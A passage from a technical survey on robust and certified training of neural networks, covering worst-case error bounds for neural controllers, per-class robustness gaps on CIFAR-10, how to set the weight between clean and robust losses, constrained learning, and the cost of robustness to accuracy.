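With ordinary training, the root-mean-square error is about 0.025, but the largest error is 0.399, about 16 times that. An error that large is serious because the controller may change its action by at most 0.5 per step. Changing only the loss barely reduced the largest error, probably because random points rarely fall in the small areas where the error peaks. Almost all of the improvement came from finding those areas and adding points there, which used a fiftieth of the data but took about 30 times the computing time.

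The largest error the optimiser finds is a guaranteed bound only if it is the true maximum. In these tests, the optimiser could evaluate at most 2,000 points per search, which is fewer than seven per dimension on an even grid over the four inputs. Like a PGD attack, it can miss the worst point and underestimate the maximum error. Bemporad acknowledges this dependence on the optimiser and that global search scales poorly, which may limit the method to small problems.

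A second way to control the error everywhere is to cover the domain with training points so densely that the network's error cannot grow large between them. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first choose the largest error ε the system can tolerate. They then design the original controller to keep the system safe even when disturbances of up to ε alter its actions. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the system also stays safe when the network replaces that controller.

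The error at a new state has three possible sources. The original controller's action may differ from its action at the nearest training point, the network's output may differ between the same two points, and the network may already be wrong at the training point. The Lipschitz constants L_MPC and L_NN are the fastest rates at which the controller's and the network's outputs can change, and ε_D is the largest error at any training point. If every state lies within

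$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{D}}{L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}}}$$

of a suitable training point, the total error is at most ε. For a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, the tolerated error was 0.05 and the allowance at training points was 0.01. The Lipschitz constants were 3.15 and 3.5, which gives δ ≈ 0.006. Covering the region at this spacing took 6,417,883 training points. In 16,000 evaluations on new trajectories, the largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times below the limit, and the network was about 35 times faster than the controller it replaced.

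The number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each concentration spans 0.4 units, about 67 times δ, so adding a fifth with the same range would multiply the data by roughly 67, to more than 400 million points. The safety margins needed to tolerate error also shrink the usable range. In a second example, a drone that moves vertically, the margins at the end of the planning horizon reduced the range of altitudes by about 31% and the range of speeds by about 37%.

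Both methods aim to bound the error over an entire domain, and each certificate depends on a quantity that is hard to establish. Bemporad's depends on the true maximum of the error. The certificate from Alsmeier and colleagues depends on the Lipschitz constant of the original controller, which they estimated from slopes at 10,000 points, so a steeper slope elsewhere would make δ too large. The controller's action can also change abruptly at the boundary between two regions, so their theorem additionally requires the nearest training point to lie on the same side of the boundary, which dense coverage doesn't ensure.

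Both methods also require the true output at any state the developer chooses. A computer can supply it by rerunning the controller when the controller is the true function, but the true fuel quantity is known only for readings that engineers have recorded. Wong and colleagues could therefore bound the effect of noise around each recorded reading, but not the error between readings.

The objection to averages applies less to the target range than to how developers evaluate it, since a developer can train on one range and still report the largest error within it. For some purposes, the average is the right measure. If the concern is total fuel consumption, an occasional large error matters little as long as most errors are small. Minimising the largest error can also direct effort to the wrong place, because it treats an error of 0.1 as equally bad everywhere. A developer could instead divide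 each error by the tolerance at that point and minimise the largest result. This would cover the whole domain and set stricter limits where errors do more harm, but it would require a tolerance for every part of the domain.

### The weakest class under attack

Unlike random noise, an attacker can target the weakest parts of a model. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warns that average robustness can give a false sense of security, because attackers can concentrate on a vulnerable class, which for a self-driving car might be humans. Similarly, natural rewordings got past a language-model defence that had resisted most other attacks.

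Applying the robust loss to all the data does not make a model equally robust everywhere. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave an early account of this problem in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020). They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, and measured the error for each class. The perturbation limit was ε = 8/255.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, ordinary training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
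|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

For cars, adversarial training lowers the error under attack by 65.7 points and raises clean error by 4.3. For cats, it lowers the error under attack by only 17.3 points and raises clean error by 23.5, so the class loses more accuracy on ordinary images than it gains under attack. Under ordinary training, clean error is already 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars, though Xu and colleagues, who report these figures, describe that disparity as negligible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* more accurately states that the gap exists in ordinary models and that adversarial training tends to widen it.

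To explain the widening, Xu and colleagues analysed two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of different widths. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the lowest average clean error lies at about −0.34, and it misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If an attacker can move each input by up to 1 towards the other class, the classes behave as if their centres were at −1 and 1. The boundary with the lowest average error under attack is then at about 0.24, closer to the hard class. With this boundary, the clean error falls to 1.3% for the easy class and rises to 18.9% for the hard one.

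In this example, the new boundary lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but raises the hard class's error under attack from 25% to 35%. A model can therefore become more robust on average while becoming less robust on one class. For CIFAR-10 cats, error under attack fell, but by far less than for the other classes in the table.

The pattern persists in newer models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates a certified robustness score for each class from how far the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the runner-up. Across 17 robust CIFAR-10 models trained in different ways, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 and "automobile" was the strongest in ten, which suggests that the weakness comes largely from the images. Models that were more robust overall also tended to have a wider gap between their strongest and weakest classes,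 so raising average robustness may leave the weakest class further behind.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, try to improve robustness on the worst class directly. They record the model's mistakes in a matrix. Each column holds the rates at which the model mistakes one true class for each of the others, so the column's sum is that class's error rate. The largest column sum, which is the worst class's error rate, is at most a constant times the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number that summarises the matrix's overall size. In simulations with random matrices, the constant was close to one. Training then puts more weight on the mistakes that contribute most to the eigenvalue.

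The method was tested on classifiers with randomised smoothing. The table gives the model's certified accuracy before and after a few additional passes of training.

| Data and length of perturbation | All classes, original | All classes, after | Worst class, original | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 71.4% | 71.8% | 38% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32% | 42% |
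| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 0.05 | 48.6% | 49.2% | 12% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, 0.15 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 2% | 4% |

In these rows, the worst class improves without lowering overall certified accuracy. Four earlier methods for reducing class gaps raised the first worst-class figure only to between 40% and 44%. But each class has only 50 test images, so the rise from 38% to 46% is four images, and the improvement in the last row is one. The results point in the same direction in every setting, which makes a real effect more likely, although the settings for each dataset largely reuse the same images. On TinyImageNet, Jin and colleagues chose the worst class from the original model's results and retested only that class after training, so they would not have detected whether another of the 200 classes had become the weakest.

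Even after the additional training, the worst CIFAR-10 class is 26 points below the average at the smallest perturbation. The method has to concentrate on the weakest classes to make robustness more even, so it too treats parts of the data differently. Unlike deliberate weighting by harm, it bases the weights on the model's errors, whether or not those errors matter to anyone.

An advocate of targeting can reply to the argument about attackers in two ways. First, some models, perhaps including the fuel sensor, are exposed to random noise but no adversary, and random noise does much less damage than an attack. Second, an attacker needs an error that is useful as well as easy to cause, which is the argument behind cost-sensitive training. The second reply depends on the developer having correctly anticipated what attackers want.

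### Limited capacity

The most general defence of targeting is that a small network cannot be both accurate and robust everywhere. Full robust training made the fuel sensor's network less accurate. The results for cats suggest a similar limit in image classifiers, since accuracy on cats fell a great deal and more than four-fifths of cat images were still misclassified under attack. If robustness will be uneven anyway, an advocate of targeting would rather decide where the network is weak, based on how much harm errors there would cause, than let the training data determine it.

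A small network can satisfy a requirement everywhere if many different outputs would meet it. The controllers that Shi and colleagues trained have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, yet the verifier proved that the stability condition holds at every state in the box. Their task is easier in one respect, because many different actions can make V fall. Robustness over the full range is more likely to reduce accuracy when each input has only one correct output, as in the fuel study.

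## What the balance weight does and how to set it

When a network can't be both accurate and robust, the balance weight λ sets the trade-off between the two. Wong and colleagues tested only λ = 0.8. The effect of other values is easy to see in a model with a single adjustable number, because a simple formula gives the best value of that number for every λ.

### A feature smaller than the noise

Suppose one fine feature of the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output equals the feature, so the true slope is 1. The model multiplies the feature by a slope w. Noise can shift the feature by up to 1.5 in either direction, enough to turn +1 into −0.5.

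Let u = 1 − w be the part of the feature that the model ignores, between 0 and 1. Without noise, the output misses the correct value by u, so the clean error is u². Under the worst noise, a true +1 reads as −0.5 and the model's output is −0.5w. This misses the correct value by 1 + 0.5w, or 1.5 − 0.5u, so the robust error is (1.5 − 0.5u)². With the robust loss on all the data, training minimises

$$\lambda u^2+(1-\lambda)(1.5-0.5u)^2$$

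As u increases, this total changes at the rate 2λu − (1 − λ)(1.5 − 0.5u). The minimum is where the rate is zero, which gives

$$u=\frac{1.5\,(1-\lambda)}{0.5+1.5\,\lambda}$$

with a cap at 1, where the model ignores the feature completely.

| λ | Ignored part u | Slope w | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
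| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first gains in robustness raise the clean error only slightly. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the robust error falls by 0.26 while the clean error rises by 0.03. Between 0.5 and 1/3, the robust error falls by 0.44 and the clean error rises by 0.64. In general, training accepts an extra unit of clean error if it lowers the robust error by more than λ/(1 − λ) units. At λ = 0.8, this threshold is 4 units.

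Lowering λ below 1/3 has no further effect, because the slope is already zero. A developer who tried only 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would get the same model three times and might conclude that λ doesn't matter.

The trade-off arises here because the noise is larger than the feature. If the noise were less than 1 in either direction, ignoring the feature would raise both errors, and the best slope would be 1 at every λ. A real input has many features, so robust training should suppress the ones that noise can reverse and keep the larger ones.

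### Targeting half the data

Now suppose that half the examples belong to the target range, and that the model can use one slope inside the range and another outside it. The standard loss averages over all the data, while the robust loss averages over the targeted half:

$$\lambda\left(\tfrac12 u_{\text{in}}^2+\tfrac12 u_{\text{out}}^2\right)+(1-\lambda)(1.5-0.5u_{\text{in}})^2$$

Outside the range, only the clean error counts, so the model uses the feature fully and u is 0. Inside the range, u is 0.33 at λ = 0.8. The table compares this model with two that must use the same slope everywhere.

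| Model | u inside | u outside | Average clean error | Robust error inside | Robust error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, λ = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.056 | 1.78 | 2.25 |
| Shared slope, λ = 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.031 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Shared slope, λ = 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

With a shared slope at λ = 0.8, targeting produces the same model as training with the robust loss on all the data, because any change made for the targeted half also applies to the other half. Lowering λ to 2/3 gives the shared-slope model the same robust error inside the range as the model with separate slopes, but twice the average clean error. Targeting can therefore save accuracy only if the model can behave differently in different regions.

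Most networks probably fall between these extremes, because some of their units respond in several regions. The fuel sensor's results are consistent with this. Compared with standard training, targeting raised the clean error more between 0.4 and 0.6, just below the target range, than in either band within it, though this comes from a single training run.

The sensor poses an additional difficulty because its developers defined the range by the true fuel quantity, which the network has to estimate from noisy readings. Near the boundary, the noise can make it impossible for the network to determine whether that quantity is inside the range.

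### The weight on a single point

The value of u inside the range rose from 0.18 to 0.33 although λ stayed at 0.8. The reason is that each loss is an average over its own data. With N examples, each one has a weight of λ/N in the standard loss. If a fraction p of them is in the target range, each targeted example also has a weight of (1 − λ)/(pN) in the robust loss. For a targeted point, the ratio of clean weight to robust weight is therefore

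$$p\lambda : (1-\lambda)$$

The narrower the range, the more the robust loss dominates inside it. The table shows this for λ = 0.8 and a model with separate slopes.

| Share of data targeted | Clean weight : robust weight | u inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 : 1 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2 : 1 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1 : 1 | 0.60 |
| 12.5% | 0.5 : 1 | 1 |

A weight that seems to favour accuracy can make the model ignore the feature throughout a narrow range. Keeping the ratio at r : 1 requires λ = r/(p + r), where p is the fraction of the data in the range. For a ratio of 4 : 1 and a range that holds a quarter of the data, λ is 0.94.

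In the sensor study, the band averages are consistent with the overall averages if about 39% of the test points lie in the target range. If the training data had the same share and each loss was averaged over its own data, the effective ratio for a targeted point was about 1.5 : 1, rather than the 4 : 1 implied by λ = 0.8.

Other programs may divide both sums by the total number of examples. The ratio is then λ : (1 − λ) regardless of the range's size, and λ = 0.8 gives u = 0.18 inside the range. Two developers who use the same λ on the same data could therefore get different models.

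Batch size can matter too, because training computes the losses on small batches. Suppose the range covers 1% of the data, and the program averages the robust loss over the targeted examples in the batch and skips it if there are none. With 512 random examples per batch, the number Wong and colleagues used, 99.4% of batches contain at least one targeted example. With 64 per batch, only 47% do, so the average weight of the robust loss falls by about half.

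A developer can avoid this by drawing the targeted examples separately, as Xhonneux and colleagues do in their continuous adversarial training of language models. In their method, however, the clean loss gives harmful requests no weight, and λ affects how the model handles them only through the parameters it also uses for ordinary requests.

Loosening a certified bound has a similar effect to changing λ. Suppose the bound in the worked example overestimates the noise by a third, as if the noise could reach 2. The robust loss becomes (2 − u)², and the best u at λ = 0.8 rises from 0.18 to 0.40. A weight that works well with an exact worst case may therefore be too low for IBP, and needs checking whenever the bound changes.

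### Conventions and schedules

Researchers write the balance in several ways, sometimes with the same letter for opposite things.

| Source | Training objective | Setting equivalent to λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | λ × standard + (1 − λ) × robust | λ = 0.8 |
| IBP training, as described by Kaulen and colleagues | κ × standard + (1 − κ) × certified | κ = 0.8 |
| Ayers and colleagues | standard + λ × robust | λ = 0.25 |
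| Zhang and Evans | standard + α × robust | α = 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP, a later certified method | α × certified + (1 − α) × adversarial | none, as it has no standard loss |

If a developer put 0.8 into the formula of Ayers and colleagues, the balance weight would be 1/1.8, or 0.56, by the fuel study's convention. In the worked example with all the data targeted, u would be 0.5 instead of 0.18.

The best α in Zhang and Evans's experiments ranged from 0.04 to 10, which corresponds to λ between 0.96 and 0.09. They used 10 to protect against a single error, a 0 being read as a 2, and 0.1 to protect all the even digits. Their robust loss averages over each class separately, and a class makes up about a tenth of MNIST. A protected image of a zero therefore had a clean-to-robust weight ratio of about 1:100, and an even digit in the broader task had a ratio of about 1:1. Protecting against a single error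 is probably easy, so training could put a large weight on it and still keep clean error below the cap.

The weight can also change during training. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the original IBP method lowers κ from 1 to 0 while the permitted perturbation grows to its full size. Training starts with the standard loss and ends with the certified loss alone. In the worked example, training would end at u = 1 however κ was lowered, because the loss has one minimum for each κ. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the schedule can affect which one training reaches.

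Later researchers considered the gradual change in κ unnecessary and dropped it. Kaulen and colleagues restored it and let an automatic search choose its start and end values along with the other training settings. They estimated how much of the variation in performance each setting explained. For IBP, the two κ values were highly important in every test, and the best trade-offs often came from larger values than usual, which put more weight on the standard loss. On two of their three benchmarks, training against larger perturbations than those used in the final evaluation was also an effective way to raise certified accuracy. A developer who varies only λ may therefore miss better models.

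### What a weighted sum can miss

The Pareto front is the set of models for which neither clean accuracy nor robustness can improve without a loss in the other. In the worked example, every u between 0 and 1 is on the front, and each can be reached with some λ between 1/3 and 1. This need not be true for a neural network.

Suppose training can reach only three models, whose losses are listed below in arbitrary units. The last three columns give the weighted sum at different values of λ.

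| Model | Clean loss | Robust loss | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 13.4 | **9.6** | **5.8** |
| B | 7 | 25 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| C | 10 | 10 | **10.0** | 10.0 | 10.0 |

B is on the Pareto front, since A is less robust and C is less accurate. But no λ gives B the lowest sum, because B has a lower sum than A only if λ is below 0.75, and a lower sum than C only if λ is above 0.83. As λ rises past 0.79, the model with the lowest sum changes from C to A. A developer who needs a robust loss of at most 25 would end up with C and a clean loss of 10, although B meets the requirement with a clean loss of 7.

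A more flexible network could remove the problem. A fourth model could always output the average of A's and C's outputs. With squared error or cross-entropy, the loss of an average output is never more than the average of the two losses, and this also holds for the worst case over a perturbation set. The new model's clean loss would therefore be at most 6 and its robust loss at most 25, so it would be better than B. A gap in the front can persist only if the network can't come close to such averages, which is more likely for a small network like the fuel sensor's than for a large one.

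Even with a flexible network, gradient descent may not find the best model for a given weight. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) warn that a fixed weight may produce a model that fails the requirement or performs unacceptably. They also note that classical learning theory limits how much the weighted sum can worsen on new data, but not how much each part can. At λ = 0.8, a sum of 0.7 could mean a clean loss of 0.5 and a robust loss of 1.5, or a clean loss of 0.1 and a robust loss of 3.1.

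### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Chamon and Ribeiro propose setting a limit on the robust loss and minimising the clean loss subject to it. Their framework allows a separate limit for any part of the data, so it can be written for a target range:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_{\text{rob}}\big(f(X_{\text{tar}}),Y_{\text{tar}}\big)\le c$$

Training uses the sum of the clean loss and μ times the robust loss, where μ is a weight that changes. After each pass through the data, the program updates it by the rule

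$$\mu\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\ell_{\text{rob}}-c)\big)$$

The weight μ rises while the robust loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. The step size η controls how fast μ changes. At any moment, the equivalent balance weight is λ = 1/(1 + μ).

In the worked example with all the data targeted, let the limit be 1.44 and η = 1. At μ = 0 the model uses the feature fully and its robust error is 2.25, which is 0.81 above the limit, so μ becomes 0.81. Retraining lowers the robust error to 1.56, and μ rises to 0.93. With further retraining, μ then rises to 0.97 and 0.99 and converges to 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 and u = 0.6.

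If the range covers only half the data and the model has separate slopes, the same limit again gives u = 0.6 inside the range, but μ settles at 0.5. The update adjusts μ for the size of the range, so the developer doesn't have to. Unlike λ, a limit therefore means the same thing from one range to another.

The final μ also measures how much the clean error would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. At μ = 1, loosening the limit from 1.44 to 1.45 lowers the clean error by about 0.01. The lowest possible robust error is 1, so no slope could meet a limit of 0.9, and μ would keep rising. A weight that never settles may therefore mean that the limit is too strict for the model.

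The method is still based on a weighted sum, so it can't select model B either. With a limit of 25, μ rises whenever training reaches A and falls whenever it reaches C, and the model switches between them. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that under certain conditions a model drawn at random from those visited during training nearly meets the limit on average. Here, an even mixture of A and C would have an average robust loss of 25. But an engineer installs one model, and A on its own has a robust loss of 40, so the developer should save models during training and check each one against the limit.

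Chamon and colleagues tested the approach on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. With ordinary training, accuracy was 85.4% on clean images and below 15% under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01. Training with a limit gave a more robust network than ordinary training and better clean accuracy than adversarial training. The weight μ climbed above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. This means λ rose from below 0.005 to at least 0.67, whereas the usual IBP schedule lowers it.

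To test whether the early robust phase had a lasting effect, they trained the finished network further on the standard loss alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on the standard loss from the start. So the order of training affected the result, as the experiments with κ also suggest.

The approach took two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training. Chamon and colleagues also chose the limits, 0.1 and 0.4, by trial and error, because they wanted particular levels of accuracy under attack but the limit applies to cross-entropy. A developer who has to try several limits is still searching for a setting, only now it is a limit instead of a balance weight. The limit is easier to choose for a regression model, where an engineer can derive it from the error the system tolerates.

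Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, instead put the limit on the clean loss and minimise the robust loss. They give the clean loss an adjustable weight ν, so that λ = ν/(1 + ν). This suits a developer who can give up only a fixed amount of accuracy and wants as much robustness as possible. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

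| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.1 (λ = 0.09) | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 0.5 (λ = 0.33) | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed weight, ν = 1 (λ = 0.5) | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| Adjusted weight, clean loss at most 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Adjusted weight, clean loss at most 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weight, clean loss at most 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

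Robey and colleagues conclude that their strong results depend on adjusting the weight during training, but the table only partly supports this. A fixed ν of 0.1 gave higher accuracy than the adjusted weight with a limit of 0.5, both on clean images and under attack. The two looser limits produced more robust networks than any fixed weight, but with lower clean accuracy than ν = 0.1. Robey and colleagues tried no fixed weight below 0.1, where the robust loss would have counted for more, so a smaller fixed weight might have done as well as the looser limits.

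The fixed-weight results also show why the worked example can't replace measurement. In the example, more weight on the clean loss always lowers the clean error. In the experiment, raising ν from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 84.5%. Chance may explain some of this drop, since the table gives only one figure for each setting. The example also describes the exact minimum on the training data. A large network may not reach that minimum, and the result may not carry over to test images.

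Robey returned to the method in the opening chapter of his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). All of these robustness experiments used an attack to estimate the robust loss. A developer could use a certified bound instead, which would make the limit reliable for the training examples.

Chamon and Ribeiro's framework also allows a limit on individual examples, with a separate weight for each one. They used it to make income predictions independent of gender. Without the limit, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of a network's predictions. With it, the network was insensitive to gender for over 99% of the test set. They did not try this version on robustness. For the fuel sensor, it could replace the mean worst-case error with a limit that holds for nearly every input.

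### Choosing λ on held-out data

A developer should choose the weight or limit based on data held out from training. The following procedure extends the one Zhang and Evans used to choose α.

1. **State the requirement.** Set the highest acceptable clean error, for the whole range and for any part of it that matters separately, and choose the measure of robust error to minimise in the target range. If robustness is the fixed requirement, cap the robust error and minimise the clean error instead.

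2. **Divide the data.** Keep a validation set for choosing λ and a test set for the final measurement, and check that both contain enough targeted examples. A fifth of the fuel sensor's 20,000 training points would include about 1,500 from the upper range. If the range covered 1% of the data, it would include only about 40.

3. **Search on a ratio scale.** Fix the averaging rule and the make-up of the batches first. Zhang and Evans then tried α at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, which corresponds to λ at 0.99, 0.91, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01. Equal steps in λ would leave large gaps near 0 and 1, where small changes in λ alter the ratio most.

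4. **Refine the best value.** Among the networks that stay below the cap, take the one with the lowest robust error and try values from an eighth of its α to eight times as much, doubling each time. In the worked example with a cap of 0.15 on clean error, the coarse search selects α = 0.1, with a robust error of 2.14. The finer search selects 0.4, which lowers the robust error to 1.86 and keeps the clean error at 0.07. The next value, 0.8, breaks the cap, so a further search between 0.4 and 0.8 would be worthwhile. If neighbouring values give very different networks however fine the search, the front may have a gap.

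5. **Vary the other settings and repeat the best runs.** A longer start on the standard loss or a larger training perturbation may improve both errors at once. Several random starting points show whether the difference between two weights is larger than the variation between runs.

6. **Verify in two stages.** Kaulen and colleagues compared candidates with fast certified bounds and kept the slow, exact check for the best ones. On CIFAR-10, they could also cut the time limit for each exact check from 1,000 seconds to 100 without changing the final Pareto fronts. For one method, this reduced the total verification time to about a sixth.

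7. **Check that targeting helps.** Train comparison networks with the robust loss on all the data, and search over λ for them as well. If one of them matches the targeted network's robust error in the range with no more clean error, targeting has gained nothing, as with the shared slope.

8. **Use the test set once.** Measure the selected network on the test data and report λ together with the share of data targeted, the averaging rule and the batch size, so that others can work out the weight on each point.

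## How much accuracy robustness has to cost

Protecting only part of the data makes sense if protecting all of it would greatly reduce accuracy. Full robust training raised the fuel sensor's clean error from 6.61% to 10.78%. Part of an increase like this may be unavoidable. The rest may come from limited data, loose bounds or poor training settings, which a developer could improve without narrowing the protected range.

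### An unavoidable conflict

The central example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is a classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η for class +1 and on −η for class −1.

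Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centre of this average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The first feature is so large that the same change hardly affects it, so a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

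To see why no model can do much better on both measures, take one with 99% clean accuracy in each class. In class −1, 5% of inputs have a first feature of +1 and weak features centred on −0.03. The model misclassifies at most 1% of the class, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of these unusual inputs. In class +1, 95% of inputs already have a first feature of +1, and the attacker can shift their weak features to make them look exactly like the unusual inputs from class −1. The model then gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. In general,

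$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the first feature and δ is the model's clean error. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

More data would not help, because the most accurate possible classifier for this problem is not robust. But the result requires perturbations of at least 2η, large enough to turn the weak features into evidence for the wrong class. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average would still have the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

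### A cost that more data can reduce

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that image benchmarks work this way. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice. People therefore classify both the original and the perturbed image correctly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate this objection, pointing out that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Robust training would stop models from using those features.

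The alternative explanation is that the training set is too small. Suppose an input has three features and the correct output always equals the first, so the correct weights are 1, 0 and 0. The only training example has all three features equal to 1 and an output of 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each feature a weight of 1/3.

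Robust training adds copies of the example with the third feature changed and the output kept the same. To fit them, the learner has to lower the third weight to its correct value of 0. It also raises the other two weights to a half each, which moves the second one further from its correct value, also 0. If the features are uncorrelated and their average squares in the real data are 1, 10 and 1, the mistake in the second weight contributes most to the clean error, which rises from 1.67 to 2.75 even though every added copy was correct.

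Robust self-training can prevent this by using unlabelled data. The developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of new inputs, then trains a second model on the original data and the newly labelled inputs with a standard and a robust loss. In the example, the second feature varies most across the unlabelled inputs, so the second model can match the first model's outputs only by keeping its weight on that feature close to 1/3.

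| Training | Weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Robust | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 1.45 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression, a model trained with robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its worst-case error equals its clean error. They assume that the outputs follow a linear rule without noise, that no perturbation changes the correct output, and that unlabelled inputs are unlimited.

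Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but the method also helped them on CIFAR-10. The next table shows results at ε = 8/255 with 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the size of the labelled training set. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
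|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training reduces the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4. The remaining loss is 4.6 points when compared with an ordinary model that used the same unlabelled images. For small rotations and shifts of the image, clean accuracy rose slightly with robust training, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

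The two studies found different effects of adding labelled data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more. Both patterns may occur on the same task. In a theoretical analysis from the same period, the gap for weak perturbations first widens and then narrows as the training set grows.

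### The additional cost of a proof

Certified training loses more accuracy than adversarial training because the network must also be easy to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared methods on the same seven-layer network, which reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training gave 78.71% clean accuracy and 35.93% under attack. IBP training gave almost the same accuracy under attack, 35.48%, but only 48.51% clean accuracy. About 30 of the 43 points that the IBP network lost therefore seem to come from making it easy to verify. The adversarially trained network had essentially no certificates, as the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

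Two newer methods reduce this loss of accuracy by relying less on the loose IBP bound. The first, SABR (Müller et al., 2023), runs an attack to find a point where the loss is high, then applies IBP to a small box around that point instead of the whole perturbation set. The box is a fraction τ of the set's size, and its centre moves inwards if part of the box would otherwise lie outside the set.

In the small network that illustrated IBP, the input of 0.5 may move by 0.1, the correct output is 1, and the true worst squared error is 0.04. IBP on the whole range gives 0.09. With τ = 0.2, if the attack finds the worst point, 0.40, SABR's box runs from 0.40 to 0.44. IBP then limits the output to between 0.80 and 0.88, which gives exactly 0.04. But the SABR loss can also be too low. If the attack stops at 0.60, the box runs from 0.56 to 0.60 and the loss is about 0.02, half the true maximum.

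MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), is simpler. It computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately, then adds them with weights of 1 − α and α. In the example, with α = 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.05 for the successful attack. For the unsuccessful attack, which found a squared error of 0.01, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.026.

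Both methods have one setting, α, that moves the loss gradually from the attack estimate to the IBP bound. Raising α makes a network easier to verify but lowers its clean accuracy, and a small α can leave the network too hard to verify. De Palma and colleagues consider being able to adjust the loss this way essential to good results. They also found that the loss closest to the true worst case did not necessarily give the best trade-off.

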